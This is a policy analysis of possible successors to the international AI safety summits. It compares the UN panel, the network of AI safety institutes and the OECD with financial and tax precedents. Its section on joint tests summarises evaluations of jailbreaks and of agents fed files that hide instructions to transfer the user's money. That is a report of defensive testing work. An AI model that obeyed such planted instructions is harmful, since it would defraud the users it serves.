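The argument is stronger on membership. Naming a body means deciding who sits on it, and the AI summits lost participants whenever their texts became more specific. China signed the Bletchley Declaration and supported the scientific report, but it was absent from the testing statement and did not sign the ministers' text on thresholds. A formal successor in 2023 would probably have started without China, or with China and a much weaker task. This was less of a problem for the G20 leaders because China wanted a seat at the FSB and the existing members were willing to give it one.

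### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created two AI bodies of its own. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has forty experts, who serve in a personal capacity and publish a summary report every year. At the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, governments and others discuss cooperation and hear the panel's findings.

The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026. More than 170 countries and over 4,200 participants took part, according to *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), a report by the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS. The panel presented its first report there and warned that existing safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities, according to the sustainable development institute IISD (2026).

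These bodies have a written mandate and a regular date on which they must produce something, which the summits gave only to Bengio's group. But they answer to the General Assembly, and the summits only offered encouragement, such as the sentence in the Paris statement. The panel has the same limit as Bengio's report, because the General Assembly wanted its findings to be relevant to policy but "non-prescriptive". The Dialogue includes nearly every government that would have to apply a common standard, but it was set up for discussion. Agreement on test methods among 170 delegations would be slow at best, given that the FSB has had trouble with only 24 countries and territories.

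There are now two scientific reports on AI risk with international backing, and having both is reasonable. The UN panel also covers AI's benefits and social effects, and countries that were never invited to Bletchley Park have a say in it. Carnegie foresaw the overlap in 2024 and advised the two groups to coordinate without merging. It argued that the UN could draw on the other report's technical depth, but that too close a tie could slow that report down or compromise it. Neither report can settle what happens when a model turns out to be dangerous, and a third would not help much with that.

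### One successor, several or none

A defender of the summits could say that they divided the work among several bodies, as the G20 did. Scientists assess the risks, the institutes do the testing, the companies wrote the first safety frameworks, and the UN holds the open debate. The OECD collects companies' reports on how they follow a G7 code of conduct. On this view, looking for a single successor is a mistake, because the field is young and several small bodies can adapt faster than one large one.

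This is a fair description of who does what, but the summits were not responsible for most of it. National governments set up the institutes, the General Assembly created the UN bodies, and the OECD's reporting grew out of the G7. The summits commissioned the scientific report, secured the companies' promises, and encouraged the institutes to form a network.

The summits also put no single body in charge of tracking the work they handed on. The G20 leaders could split a problem such as credit rating agencies among several authorities because the FSB was responsible for noticing if one of them fell behind. When governments missed their own Paris deadline for risk thresholds, no body was responsible for reporting it. If the International AI Safety Report finds that a common safeguard doesn't work, it can publish the finding, but the summits haven't instructed any institute, company or UN body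 to act on it.

The summits can reasonably be said to have named a successor for the science, and they pointed to one for testing. They named none for rules, and gave nobody responsibility for the common safety standards that the participants at Bletchley Park agreed were needed. The institutes were the most likely candidates to fill that gap, since they belong to governments and, like bank supervisors, examine the product themselves.

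## The network of AI safety institutes as a possible successor

The international network of AI safety institutes is the closest thing the AI summits have to a successor for their work on testing. Its ten members have published three joint tests and agreed on written guidance for testing AI models. But no summit gave the network a task with a deadline, and most of its members can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. The network is more like the Financial Stability Forum of 1999 than the FSB that replaced it.

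### Launch and changes of name

Institutes and government offices from ten members launched the network in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, six months after leaders in Seoul announced a "shared ambition" to build one. The members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy signed the Seoul text but take part only through the EU, while Kenya joined without having signed it.

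The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024) describes the members as "technical organisations" and the network as a forum. The members planned to work on research, testing, shared ways of interpreting test results, and help for countries with less expertise. They qualified each of these four plans with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". The statement sets no deadline, budget or duty to report, and it omits the incident tracking that the leaders in Seoul had suggested.

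The United States became the network's first chair. The members still had to discuss its governance and how often it would meet, according to the launch fact sheet (2024) from NIST, the American standards agency that housed the US institute. Governments and private funders pledged more than $11 million for research on AI-generated fakes and related work. About a third was to come from USAID, the American aid agency, which the Trump administration closed the following year.

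The British and American institutes, and later the network itself, dropped the word "safety" from their names. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and in June the Trump administration turned the American one into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with all ten members remaining. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presented this as a change of focus towards the science of measurement, and announced that Britain would be Network Coordinator.

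### The joint tests

The network tested "agents" last. An agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a task in several steps.

| Test | Models | Tasks | Who ran the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, autumn 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | School mathematics, reading comprehension, and general knowledge in 14 languages | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore |
| Languages, early 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Harmful requests of five kinds, in ten languages | Singapore; Australia and Japan repeated one language each |
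| Agents: fraud and data leaks, mid-2025 | Two unnamed models | 156 tasks in each of nine languages | Singapore; France and South Korea ran variations |
| Agents: hacking, mid-2025 | Two unnamed open models | 119 tasks from two public collections | United Kingdom, Australia, EU AI Office |

In the pilot, three institutes gave Meta's Llama 3.1 the same school mathematics problems. The American institute measured 96.4 percent accuracy and Singapore's measured 89.9 percent, although both had first shown the model the same worked examples. The members then shared their code and read the model's answers together, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. The gap came from differences in how each program extracted the final answer from the model's text and how long an answer it allowed. After they fixed this, Singapore's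 score rose to 96.2 percent.

The institutes couldn't fix the gap in reading comprehension scores in the same way, because it came from a choice, not a mistake. The American institute had refined its instructions and told the model to reason step by step, and the model scored 82.7. It scored 77.5 for Singapore and 73.3 for Britain, which used basic instructions and no examples.

Differences of this size would matter a great deal in a rule. If governments required extra safeguards for any model that scored above 80 on a test of dangerous knowledge, the same model could need them in the United States but not in Britain. The Basel Committee introduced its output floor to deal with a similar problem in banks' own risk models.

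For the language test, the members translated more than 6,000 prompts. A third AI model judged the answers, and human reviewers checked its work. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that safeguards were generally a little weaker outside English, though within about 10 to 15 percent of the English results. They were weakest against "jailbreaks", prompts designed to trick a model into ignoring its rules. In Kiswahili, Malay and three other languages, models sometimes warned the user and then gave part of the harmful instructions anyway. The results come from a single run with few reviewers per language, so small differences between languages mean little. The members also learned that a literal translation can change the test. For example, an English name left in a Korean prompt makes it a mix of two languages.

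The agent test on fraud and data leaks was harder to design. In some tasks the user asked for something criminal. In others the request was harmless, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that one model passed 46 percent of the tasks on average and the other 23 percent. These pass rates overstate the danger, because a model could also fail by refusing a harmless task or by being unable to use the tools. In English, about 30 percent of the harmless tasks ended in execution failures.

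The AI judges did worse than in the language test. UK AISI's summary, *International joint testing exercise*, reports that on average one judge disagreed with human reviewers on about 23 percent of tasks and the other on about 28 percent. In one case the judges classed a transfer of money out of stolen accounts as harmless. They were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Automated judges make large tests affordable, but a regulator that relied on them would get its least reliable results in the languages with the fewest experts to check them.

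In the hacking test, the three institutes changed one setting at a time to see which affected the score, and most made little difference. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process brought almost no extra successes, and the choice of task collection mattered far more than any setting. Raising the "temperature", which makes a model's output more random, lowered the score of one of the two models. The full report identifies that model as Model E, but the British summary identifies it as Model F.

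The United States had helped lead the pilot but did not take part in the agent test, although the hacking strand used code that CAISI had written. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined the role of every member in the three exercises. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya moved from reviewing answers in Kiswahili to writing new tasks on fraud, but there is no record that it ran a model in any of the tests. There is no record that Canada ran one either, so national wealth doesn't explain the whole pattern. The records don't show whether either country wanted a larger role. Still, a member that has only supplied translations and tasks may not be able to check another member's result independently.

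Adan and colleagues found no joint test published after July 2025. The network has turned to written guidance instead. In February 2026 it published a list of agreed practices and open questions, and in July it completed its first best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), under its new initials, NAAIMES. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the document gives outside testers advice on how to choose a test, keep results comparable, draw out a model's best performance and keep proper records. The members plan further guidance, mainly on agents.

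Those four subjects do not include how dangerous a model may be before somebody has to act. The guidance is like an agreement on how to calculate a bank's capital ratio that sets no minimum. Such an agreement is still useful, because the central bank governors could hardly have agreed on 7 percent in 2010 if each country had counted capital differently.

### The network and the FSB

The table compares the network with the FSB as it stands today.

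| Function | FSB | Institute network |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Finance ministries, central banks and regulators from 24 countries and territories, including China, and EU institutions | Institutes or offices from nine countries and the EU, without China |
| Secretariat | About 40 staff, paid for by the Bank for International Settlements | One member, now Britain, coordinates |
| Mandate from leaders | Eight tasks in 2009, then a series of assignments with dates | A "shared ambition" in Seoul; the members wrote their own mission |
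| Standards | Adopts its own and reviews the work of other standard setters | Voluntary guidance on how to test |
| Peer review | Members commit to it and publish the results | No commitment to it |
| Powers at home | Many members write or enforce financial rules | Most members test by agreement with developers |
| Reporting | To G20 ministers and leaders | Publishes its work, with no duty to report to a summit |

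The network resembles the FSF, which also put no obligations on its members and drifted after its first reports. The network has stayed active longer, but nobody was waiting for a fourth joint test, and more than a year has passed without one. Leaders have not given it the wider membership, obligations and dated tasks that the FSB received in 2009.

The joint tests are the closest the network comes to peer review. Singapore corrected its mathematics score because two other institutes had read its code, and few outside reviews of a regulator go into that much detail. But the FSB and the Basel Committee review countries against a common text and publish findings that name the country. The network had no such text until July 2026. It also does not link results to individual models. In the language test it named the two models but not which results belonged to which, and in the agent test it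 named neither model. This was reasonable for research on methods, given the small samples, but it means a regulator could not use the results to demand changes from a developer.

### What the institutes can require

A bank supervisor can demand a bank's records. An AI safety institute usually has to ask.

In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute test their models before and after release. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, noted that the agreements were not legally binding. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to early testing in May 2026, so all five major American developers now take part voluntarily, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The following month, President Trump signed an order that lets developers offer their most capable models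 to the government for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. DW reported that this framework is also voluntary.

The American government can compel developers by other means. In June 2026 it used export controls to restrict access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. It lifted the controls at the end of the month, after Anthropic agreed to work with the government on security and report malicious activity. Export controls are a power of the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI. They govern who may receive a model but don't give CAISI a right to test it.

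Britain's institute also tests models by agreement with their developers. Singapore's is based at a university and South Korea's at a state research institute, and neither is a regulator.

The EU AI Office is the exception. It is part of the European Commission, which enforces the EU's AI Act. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model, obtain access to the model and evaluate it. It can order the developer to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model from the European market, and can fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are close to those of a bank supervisor. If the network agreed on a common test, the AI Office could immediately use it in a case with legal consequences.

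However, the AI Act does not apply to a model that its developer keeps off the European market. The EU has the strongest legal powers of any member of the network, but it had to negotiate for access to Anthropic's Mythos like the others. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) recounts that Anthropic offered the EU access in early June 2026 after weeks of negotiation, and that the EU lost it days later because of the American export controls.

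### The case for the network

The institutes employ people who can test a model themselves, which summit leaders and their diplomats cannot do. When the pilot produced scores of 96.4 and 89.9, the institutes found the fault in the code, whereas a committee of officials might have argued over what the scores meant.

Some members also have access to models that outsiders can't see. CAISI has agreements with the five American developers, and the British institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. An institute with early access can find a danger while the developer can still fix it, which the International AI Safety Report can't do.

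The network's small size also makes technical details easier to settle than at the UN's Global Dialogue. Rebecca Finlay heads the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies and civil society groups together. She calls the network "one of the most tangible policy innovations of the AI Summit Series" in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (Finlay, 2026). She wants governments to strengthen it and link it to the UN's scientific panel, so that more of the world has a say in what the institutes measure. This would keep the network small without leaving the choice of tests entirely to its members.

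Defenders of the network could also point to the history of the Basel Committee. Central bank governors from a small group of rich countries founded the Committee in 1974, and it spent its early years working out how supervisors should share information and divide their work. It did not agree on its first common capital standard until 1988. By that measure, a network that produced its first guidance in 20 months is not slow. But the Basel Committee's members answered to the governors who had appointed them and were already supervisors with legal powers, so they could apply a standard once they agreed on it.

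### The case against

One objection is that the network's two most important members have changed their priorities. TIME reported that Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, warned the launch meeting against advancing AI as fast as possible "without thinking of the consequences". Seven months later her successor, Howard Lutnick, announced CAISI, promising that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", as quoted in Capacity's *Trump overhauls Biden-era AI Safety Institute to create new 'Innovation Centre'*. The same article cites a Wired report that staff were told to work on reducing ideological bias in AI and on "America First" efforts. CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, was reportedly pushed out after four days, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

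Testing has changed less than the language around it. CAISI tests models from more developers than it did under President Biden. When NIST dropped "safety" from the name of its industry consortium in May 2026, it kept a group on chemical and biological security, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. The new name of Britain's institute emphasizes security, but the institute still tests for the dangers discussed at Bletchley Park, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

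American willingness to share has changed much more. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) described the administration as blocking allies from the most powerful models. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the British institute until the US government had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. Anthropic did not provide its Mythos 5.1 model. Henry de Zoete, who now directs the institute, acknowledged this in a letter to a parliamentary committee, but said the institute still had early access to other leading models.

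The White House reversed its request within weeks, as the Business Times reported on 11 October in *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed the reversal the next day. Asked how long the arrangement would last, he said that a country reliant on "someone else's technology" must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Britain has the best-funded institute in the world and coordinates the network. If it can lose access because of one request from Washington, Kenya or Canada can't count on having any.

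Developers may cooperate with the institutes partly because the institutes lack power. A company that shows an unreleased model to a research body gets free advice, whereas a regulator might delay the launch. Giving the institutes legal powers could therefore reduce developers' goodwill, at least at first. But bank supervisors receive far more sensitive information than AI institutes do, because banks have to provide it. Goodwill is also least dependable when a test is likely to go badly for the developer.

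China's absence limits what any common standard could achieve, because a standard from the network would not apply to Chinese developers at home. The FSB would likewise have been much weaker if it had left out one of the world's largest banking systems. Chinese institutions set up a counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, in February 2025, and it could possibly join the network. But the most useful tests are also the most sensitive. A good test of whether a model can break into a power grid contains knowledge about how to do it, and the United States would be very reluctant to share that with China. The members could invite China to work on less sensitive methods, such as how to translate a test or check an AI judge.

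The network also has no regular way to bring a problem to political leaders. In October 2026, about 400 scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body to set standards for containing AI models with advanced hacking abilities and to keep a register of serious incidents, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). The leaders in Seoul had imagined that the network might track incidents. If it had done so and reported to the summits every year, the scientists might have asked governments to strengthen the network instead.

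### A text for Seoul or Paris

The Seoul summit produced the two parts of a handover, a body and a task, but did not connect them. The leaders gave their network of AI safety institutes no task with a deadline, and the ministers named no body to draft their risk thresholds. One more sentence in the summit's texts, asking the network to draft the thresholds and report to the ministers in Paris, would have met four of the five tests.

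To meet the fifth, governments would also have had to promise that a domestic body could require a test and act on the result. The institute itself didn't need this legal power, because a ministry or regulator could have held it and used the institute as its laboratory.

The network could not have set thresholds for biological weapons by the February 2025 deadline. It started in November 2024, less than three months before the Paris summit, and in its first exercise three institutes had trouble agreeing on a score in school mathematics. A more realistic text would have called for a common test method for one danger by Paris and a proposed threshold a year later. Unlike the FSF in 2008, the institutes had no plan ready for leaders to adopt.

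Most members would probably have accepted this in Seoul, except for the promise of legal powers. They had already said they intended to report progress, and the ministers wanted thresholds. The EU had just passed its AI Act and would have had little to lose. The Biden administration was keen enough to chair the network, but it couldn't promise new powers without Congress. It would also have kept the most sensitive work within the US government. At the network's launch, NIST announced a separate American task force, with the Defense Department and the National Security Agency, to test models for national security risks.

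The network's members would not have agreed to a handover in Paris, because the United States and Britain would not sign even the summit's general statement. The network did have work to show and a list of next steps, having presented its language test there on 11 and 12 February 2025 (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*, 2025). The other eight members could have gone ahead, but they would have lost the two institutes with the best access to American models.

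Britain will have another chance to propose such a text in 2027, when it holds the G20 presidency and may still be coordinating the network. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants "a single set of global principles and standards" for frontier AI and has said this will be the presidency's main focus, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. Trump, whose agreement the G20 needs, has already dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme", according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. China, India and Brazil would also have to accept giving a task to a network in which they have no seat. Trump might accept a request for common test methods with a deadline, since CAISI already helps to write such methods, and the other three countries might accept it if G20 members outside the network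 could take part. The G20 would almost certainly not agree to request binding thresholds.

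## The OECD as a possible successor

The OECD has much of what the institute network lacks, including a large permanent staff, its own data and long experience of getting governments to review one another. For the G20, it also rewrote the rules against corporate tax avoidance, a bigger job than any the AI summits have handed over, and it brought in China and India although neither is an OECD member. But it has no laboratory for testing AI models, so it would be better suited to monitoring than to testing. China also takes no part in the OECD's AI partnership, and the OECD's tax forum exempted American companies from much of its latest deal when the United States objected.

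### Principles, partners and incident counts

The OECD's members adopted the first intergovernmental principles on AI in May 2019. The five principles cover human well-being, rights and fairness, transparency, safety, and accountability. They are accompanied by five recommendations to governments on topics such as research and skills, and neither set is legally binding. In June 2019 the G20 leaders welcomed principles drawn from the OECD's text, so China, which belongs to the G20 but not the OECD, has accepted much of the wording.

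The members revised the principles in May 2024, after chatbots had spread to the general public. They added more on false information and the environment, and said that people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down a system that risks causing undue harm. They did not say how much harm is undue. The OECD's secretary-general, Mathias Cormann, said in New Delhi in February 2026 that 50 countries backed the principles, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026).

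In July 2024 the OECD merged its AI work with the Global Partnership on AI, which France and Canada had started. The merger matters mainly because countries outside the OECD, such as India, Brazil and Singapore, now participate in the partnership as equals of OECD members. China is not a member of the partnership. The OECD provides the staff. Ministers' priorities for the partnership include live data on computing capacity and investment, and analysis of AI agents.

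The OECD also counts AI incidents and hazards that appear in the news. Cormann told the New Delhi summit that the monthly average had risen from 92 in 2022 to 324 in 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote by Mathias Cormann OECD Secretary-General India AI Impact*. Some of that rise must come from wider use of AI and more press interest. The count also misses whatever a company does not disclose, such as a dangerous test result from an unreleased model.

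The OECD has written a common format for reporting incidents so that it can collect better evidence. According to Digital Watch's summary of his remarks, Cormann suggested that this work could grow into an international incident response centre. Such a centre would be close to the register that 400 scientists have called for, but a register depends on reports from companies or governments, and no summit has asked them to submit any.

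### The Hiroshima reporting framework

The OECD's most relevant assignment came from the G7. In 2023, under Japan's presidency, the G7 agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, with 11 actions such as finding and reducing risks, reporting publicly and labelling AI-made content. In March 2024, G7 ministers meeting in Trento, Italy, decided that use of the code should be monitored. The UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process reporting* (2024) records that the G7 called on the OECD to develop a way to monitor it. The OECD tested a questionnaire that summer and launched it in February 2025, around the time of the Paris summit.

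Any organisation that develops or deploys advanced AI can fill it in, provided it is in an OECD country, a member country of the Global Partnership or a country that has adopted the OECD's principles. This rules out companies in China, including Zhipu.ai, which signed the Seoul commitments. Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, studied the first round, using the reports themselves, interviews and a survey with 110 responses. They describe 39 questions under seven headings:

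- finding and evaluating risks;
- managing risks and keeping information secure;
- publishing what the systems can and can't do;
- internal governance and the handling of incidents;
- telling users that they are dealing with AI;
- research on safety;
- benefits to society.

By late November 2025, 24 organisations had reported under the framework. Nine were Japanese, seven were American, and the rest came from Canada, Germany, Denmark, Israel, Romania and South Korea. The 24 included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI (OECD, 2025), so the framework reached several of the most important developers. It also reached three firms with fewer than ten employees.

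The OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI* describes common practices in the first 19 reports. All the organisations reported using several layers of protection, and a growing number were using AI to test AI. Firms that sell to consumers often published details of their models, while firms that sell to other businesses tended to share them privately. Watermarks and other tools that help people recognise AI-made content were still at an early stage, and a few large companies led their use.

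It was much harder to learn from the reports whether any of this worked. Bogen and colleagues found that most organisations didn't clearly separate what they already did from what they planned to do, and that they rarely gave figures such as error rates. A third of the organisations relied heavily on links to other documents, which a company can change later. Part of the problem was the form, because many questions amounted to "Does your organization do X?", which a company could answer with a general description. TELUS Digital marked several sections as not applicable because it doesn't deploy advanced AI.

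The OECD's staff check only that an organisation is in an eligible country, has answered every question, and has provided working links. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* states that the secretariat "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions". If a developer writes that outside experts try to break every model before release, nobody at the OECD will ask who the experts were, whether they had enough time, or what happened when they succeeded.

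The OECD may remove an organisation from its list if the organisation's conduct differs from its report. OECD staff don't look for such cases, so a journalist, a researcher or a rival would have to find them. The organisation would then lose its listing on a website, and the OECD says a listing is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance.

Stricter checking might drive companies away. Bogen and colleagues recount that researchers at the University of Tokyo interviewed 11 of the participating organisations and met objections to a proposal for scoring the reports. Even under the present terms, fewer than half of the 17 organisations on the task force that helped develop the framework had responded to it.

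The OECD released a simpler version of the form on 28 May 2026. It has separate questions for organisations that build models, build applications or only use them, and it covers AI agents. More than 50 organisations promised to report, including Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and India's Infosys, according to the OECD (2026). The list also includes the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school. An organisation that wants AI used responsibly across the economy has good reason to welcome both, but neither will build a model that can help someone make a weapon. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* set 1 September as the cut-off for its next review.

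### The tax project for the G20

The OECD has done far more demanding work for the G20 on base erosion and profit shifting (BEPS), the ways multinational companies move profits on paper to places with low taxes.

Suppose a company's French subsidiary earns €100 million a year, and France taxes profits at 25 percent. The group moves ownership of its brand to a subsidiary in a country with no corporate tax, and the French subsidiary pays that subsidiary €80 million a year to use the name. France can now tax only €20 million of profit, so it collects €5 million instead of €25 million. The OECD estimated in 2015 that such methods cost governments between $100 billion and $240 billion a year.

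In 2012 the G20 leaders said they would follow the OECD's work on the problem. According to the G20's 2013 tax annex, the OECD delivered a first report in February 2013 in response to a G20 mandate, then an action plan it had developed with G20 members. In the St Petersburg declaration of September 2013, quoted in TaxLive's *G20 leaders declaration on BEPS tax avoidance and tax transparancy*, the leaders "fully endorse" the plan and encourage "all interested countries" to take part.

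The plan had 15 actions with deadlines running to the end of 2015, and the OECD published its final reports on all of them that October. The G20 members outside the OECD, including China and India, took part in the work as equals.

The 15 actions varied in strictness. Four led to minimum standards that countries had to adopt, subject to review by other countries. One of these standards requires large multinationals to tell tax authorities their profits, taxes paid and number of employees in each country. Most of the other actions produced recommendations. Because many loopholes were in bilateral tax treaties, the participants did not rely on soft law alone. They also negotiated one treaty that amends many others at once, although the United States never signed it.

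In 2016 the OECD opened the work to any country willing to apply the minimum standards, through a forum called the Inclusive Framework. Members work on an equal footing in the OECD's tax committee and review one another's compliance. By January 2026 the forum had 147 member countries and territories, about six times as many as the FSB.

One of these reviews covers tax rulings, in which a tax authority tells a company in advance how it will treat an arrangement. A secret ruling in one country can cost another country revenue, so the standard requires authorities to send the affected countries information about certain rulings. Transfer Pricing News' *OECD publishes peer review reports on harmful tax practices* (2025) reports that authorities had exchanged information more than 64,000 times about some 28,500 rulings, and that 113 jurisdictions fully met the standard. The Hiroshima framework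 lacks this sort of checking, in which reviewers have a common standard and can see whether a government sent the information.

The OECD has also kept reporting to the G20. The forum prepared the OECD's *A Decade of the BEPS Initiative* (2025), which reviews all 15 measures, for the finance ministers' meeting of October 2025. The review credits the project with changing expectations of companies, though the forum was judging its own work.

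### The minimum tax and the American exemption

The forum then attempted a more ambitious pair of reforms, which more than 135 members agreed on in October 2021. Pillar One would let countries where the largest companies have customers tax a share of those companies' profits, even if the companies have no office there. Pillar Two is a minimum tax of 15 percent on large multinationals.

In the French example, the minimum tax on the €80 million is €12 million, leaving aside an allowance for real staff and buildings. Shifting the profits therefore saves the group €8 million, down from €20 million. The zero-tax country may collect the tax itself. If it doesn't, the parent company's country may, and if neither does, other countries where the group operates may. This last step, which has no equivalent in Basel III, also weakens the usual reason to stay out of an agreement, because a country can't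 protect its companies from the tax by refusing to apply it.

The United States objected for that reason. In June 2025 American lawmakers were considering a new tax to retaliate against countries whose taxes they thought unfair. Under a G7 bargain described in RSM's *OECD package offers path for US multinational enterprises* (2026), the lawmakers then dropped the tax and the other governments agreed to exempt American groups from the main minimum tax rules. The Irish government's *OECD Side-by-Side Agreement Statement* (2026) says that the G7 and then the G20 asked the forum to design a solution.

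On 5 January 2026, all 147 members agreed that other countries can no longer use the minimum tax rules to collect what an American group owes on low-taxed profits elsewhere, according to the OECD's *International community agrees way forward on global minimum tax package*. The official reason is that American law already taxes these groups enough, according to Mayer Brown's *OECD Pillar Two Side-by-Side System and New Safe Harbors* (2026). The United States taxes their foreign income at about 14 percent, but on the total, so high taxes in one country can make up for low taxes in another. The zero-tax country in the example could still choose to collect the €12 million from an American group.

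In *The OECD's "Side-by-Side" System Preserves, But Weakens, the Global Minimum Tax*, a brief from an American coalition against tax abuse, Milin and Georges (2026) conclude that the compromise weakens the tax but is better than abandoning it, which seems right. More than 60 countries had adopted the tax by August 2026, according to GGI's *Cross-border Tax Planning After OECD Pillar Two* (2026). In September the forum published a method for reviewing their laws, which each country had until then assessed for itself, as Mondaq's *OECD Releases New Pillar Two Guidance* (2026) explains.

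Pillar One has done worse. The talks stalled, and some countries have taxed digital companies on their own. Armitage and Perez (2026), in *Financier Worldwide Indepth Features Global Tax 2026*, write that the United States has answered such taxes with tariffs and the threat of a retaliatory tax. But the United States hasn't left the talks. In May the G7, including the United States, said it expected an OECD progress report on digital taxation by the end of 2026, according to Bloomberg Tax's *G7 Expects OECD Progress Report on Digital Tax Talks by Year-End* (2026). On 30 October the forum's members assigned the OECD to plan further work, as Law360's *Countries Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy* reported.

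### China and India without OECD membership

The tax project shows that the OECD can work with China and India without admitting them. Both joined while the rules were still under negotiation, stayed on in the wider forum and supported the 2021 deal. In December 2025 India hosted the yearly meeting of a related OECD forum on tax transparency, according to Orbitax's *18th Plenary Meeting of the Global Forum on Transparency* (2025). Taking part doesn't prove that a country applies everything it agreed to, but it is a start, and the institute network has not brought in either country.

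The OECD's work on AI already partly includes India, which belongs to the Global Partnership on AI. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* (2026) notes that Infosys helped host an event on the framework in New Delhi.

China would be harder to bring in. It joined the tax project through the G20, where it has a seat, while the request on AI came from the G7, where it has none. It also had revenue to gain from closing tax loopholes. On AI safety, it would have to believe that a common standard served its interests and was not a way for the United States and its allies to inspect its companies. Governments would also be warier of sharing tests of AI models' hacking abilities than they are of sharing tax rulings. The OECD would have its best chance of including China if the request came from the G20 and China had a seat during the drafting. Even then, China would have no vote on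 the OECD's budget or the choice of its secretary-general, because only full members decide those.

### The case for the OECD

The OECD could begin monitoring AI policy quickly because it already does some of this work. It has staff, a record of national policies, a reporting form that leading developers have filled in, and a public place to publish their answers. The network of institutes would have to build most of this.

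Peer review may be the OECD's greatest strength. Member governments are used to having other members examine their tax rules, economies and aid spending, and to seeing the results published. A review of AI policy could start by asking whether a country has named a body to test advanced models, whether that body can require a test, and what happens if a model fails. Reviewers could answer all three questions from laws and official records, without seeing confidential test results.

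The OECD also has members on both sides of the Atlantic, and the United States has kept working with it on tax despite their disputes. American companies filed nearly a third of the first Hiroshima reports. It helps that the United States tolerates the OECD, because the AI summits have trouble getting a US signature.

### The case against

The American exemption is a bad sign for AI. The minimum tax is still useful without American groups because many large companies are based in other countries. Most of the leading AI developers are American, so a safety standard with a similar exemption would exclude most of the developers it was meant to cover. Host countries could still apply their own rules, as the EU does, but they wouldn't need the OECD for that.

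Poorer countries have their own reasons to doubt the OECD. In 2026 the forum's 147 members worked out the details of a bargain that seven rich governments had struck first. Kenya, Nigeria, Pakistan and Sri Lanka had already declined to join the 2021 deal, and African countries led a successful push for a tax convention at the United Nations, where every country has a vote. During talks on the convention in August 2026, some governments supported requiring countries to renegotiate tax treaties to fit it, according to Law360's *Nations Defend UN Tax Pact Requiring Treaty Renegotiations*. The OECD can point to the local top-up taxes, which give low-tax countries the first claim on the revenue. But not all countries are convinced that equal footing in a committee gives them equal influence, and the Oxford Martin memo predicted similar distrust if the OECD housed the AI summits' secretariat.

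A more basic problem is that the OECD has no laboratory. Its staff can compare laws and read a company's safety framework, but they can't test whether a model will help with a cyberattack. Hiring testers would take years, and developers have little reason to show unreleased models to one more organisation.

The OECD also works mostly with ministries of finance, economy and digital affairs, which are the wrong audience for the worst risks. They suited the tax project because finance ministries run tax policy. The people who know most about biological weapons or attacks on power grids work in security agencies and specialised laboratories, which don't usually bring their problems to the OECD. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* argues that neither the OECD nor the other established forums focus on the most capable systems, and the broad membership of the new Hiroshima list supports this.

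Finally, the OECD is slow by the standards of AI. It took about two and a half years to get from its first tax report to the 15 final ones, which is quick for diplomacy. A safety standard that took as long would arrive several generations of models late. The OECD has had AI principles since 2019, so it can't shorten the work by setting out principles first.

### The OECD and the network on the five tests

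The table applies the five tests to both candidates and, for comparison, to the OECD's tax project. The entries are judgements about what each body received and could do.

| Test | Institute network | OECD: Hiroshima framework | OECD: tax project of 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
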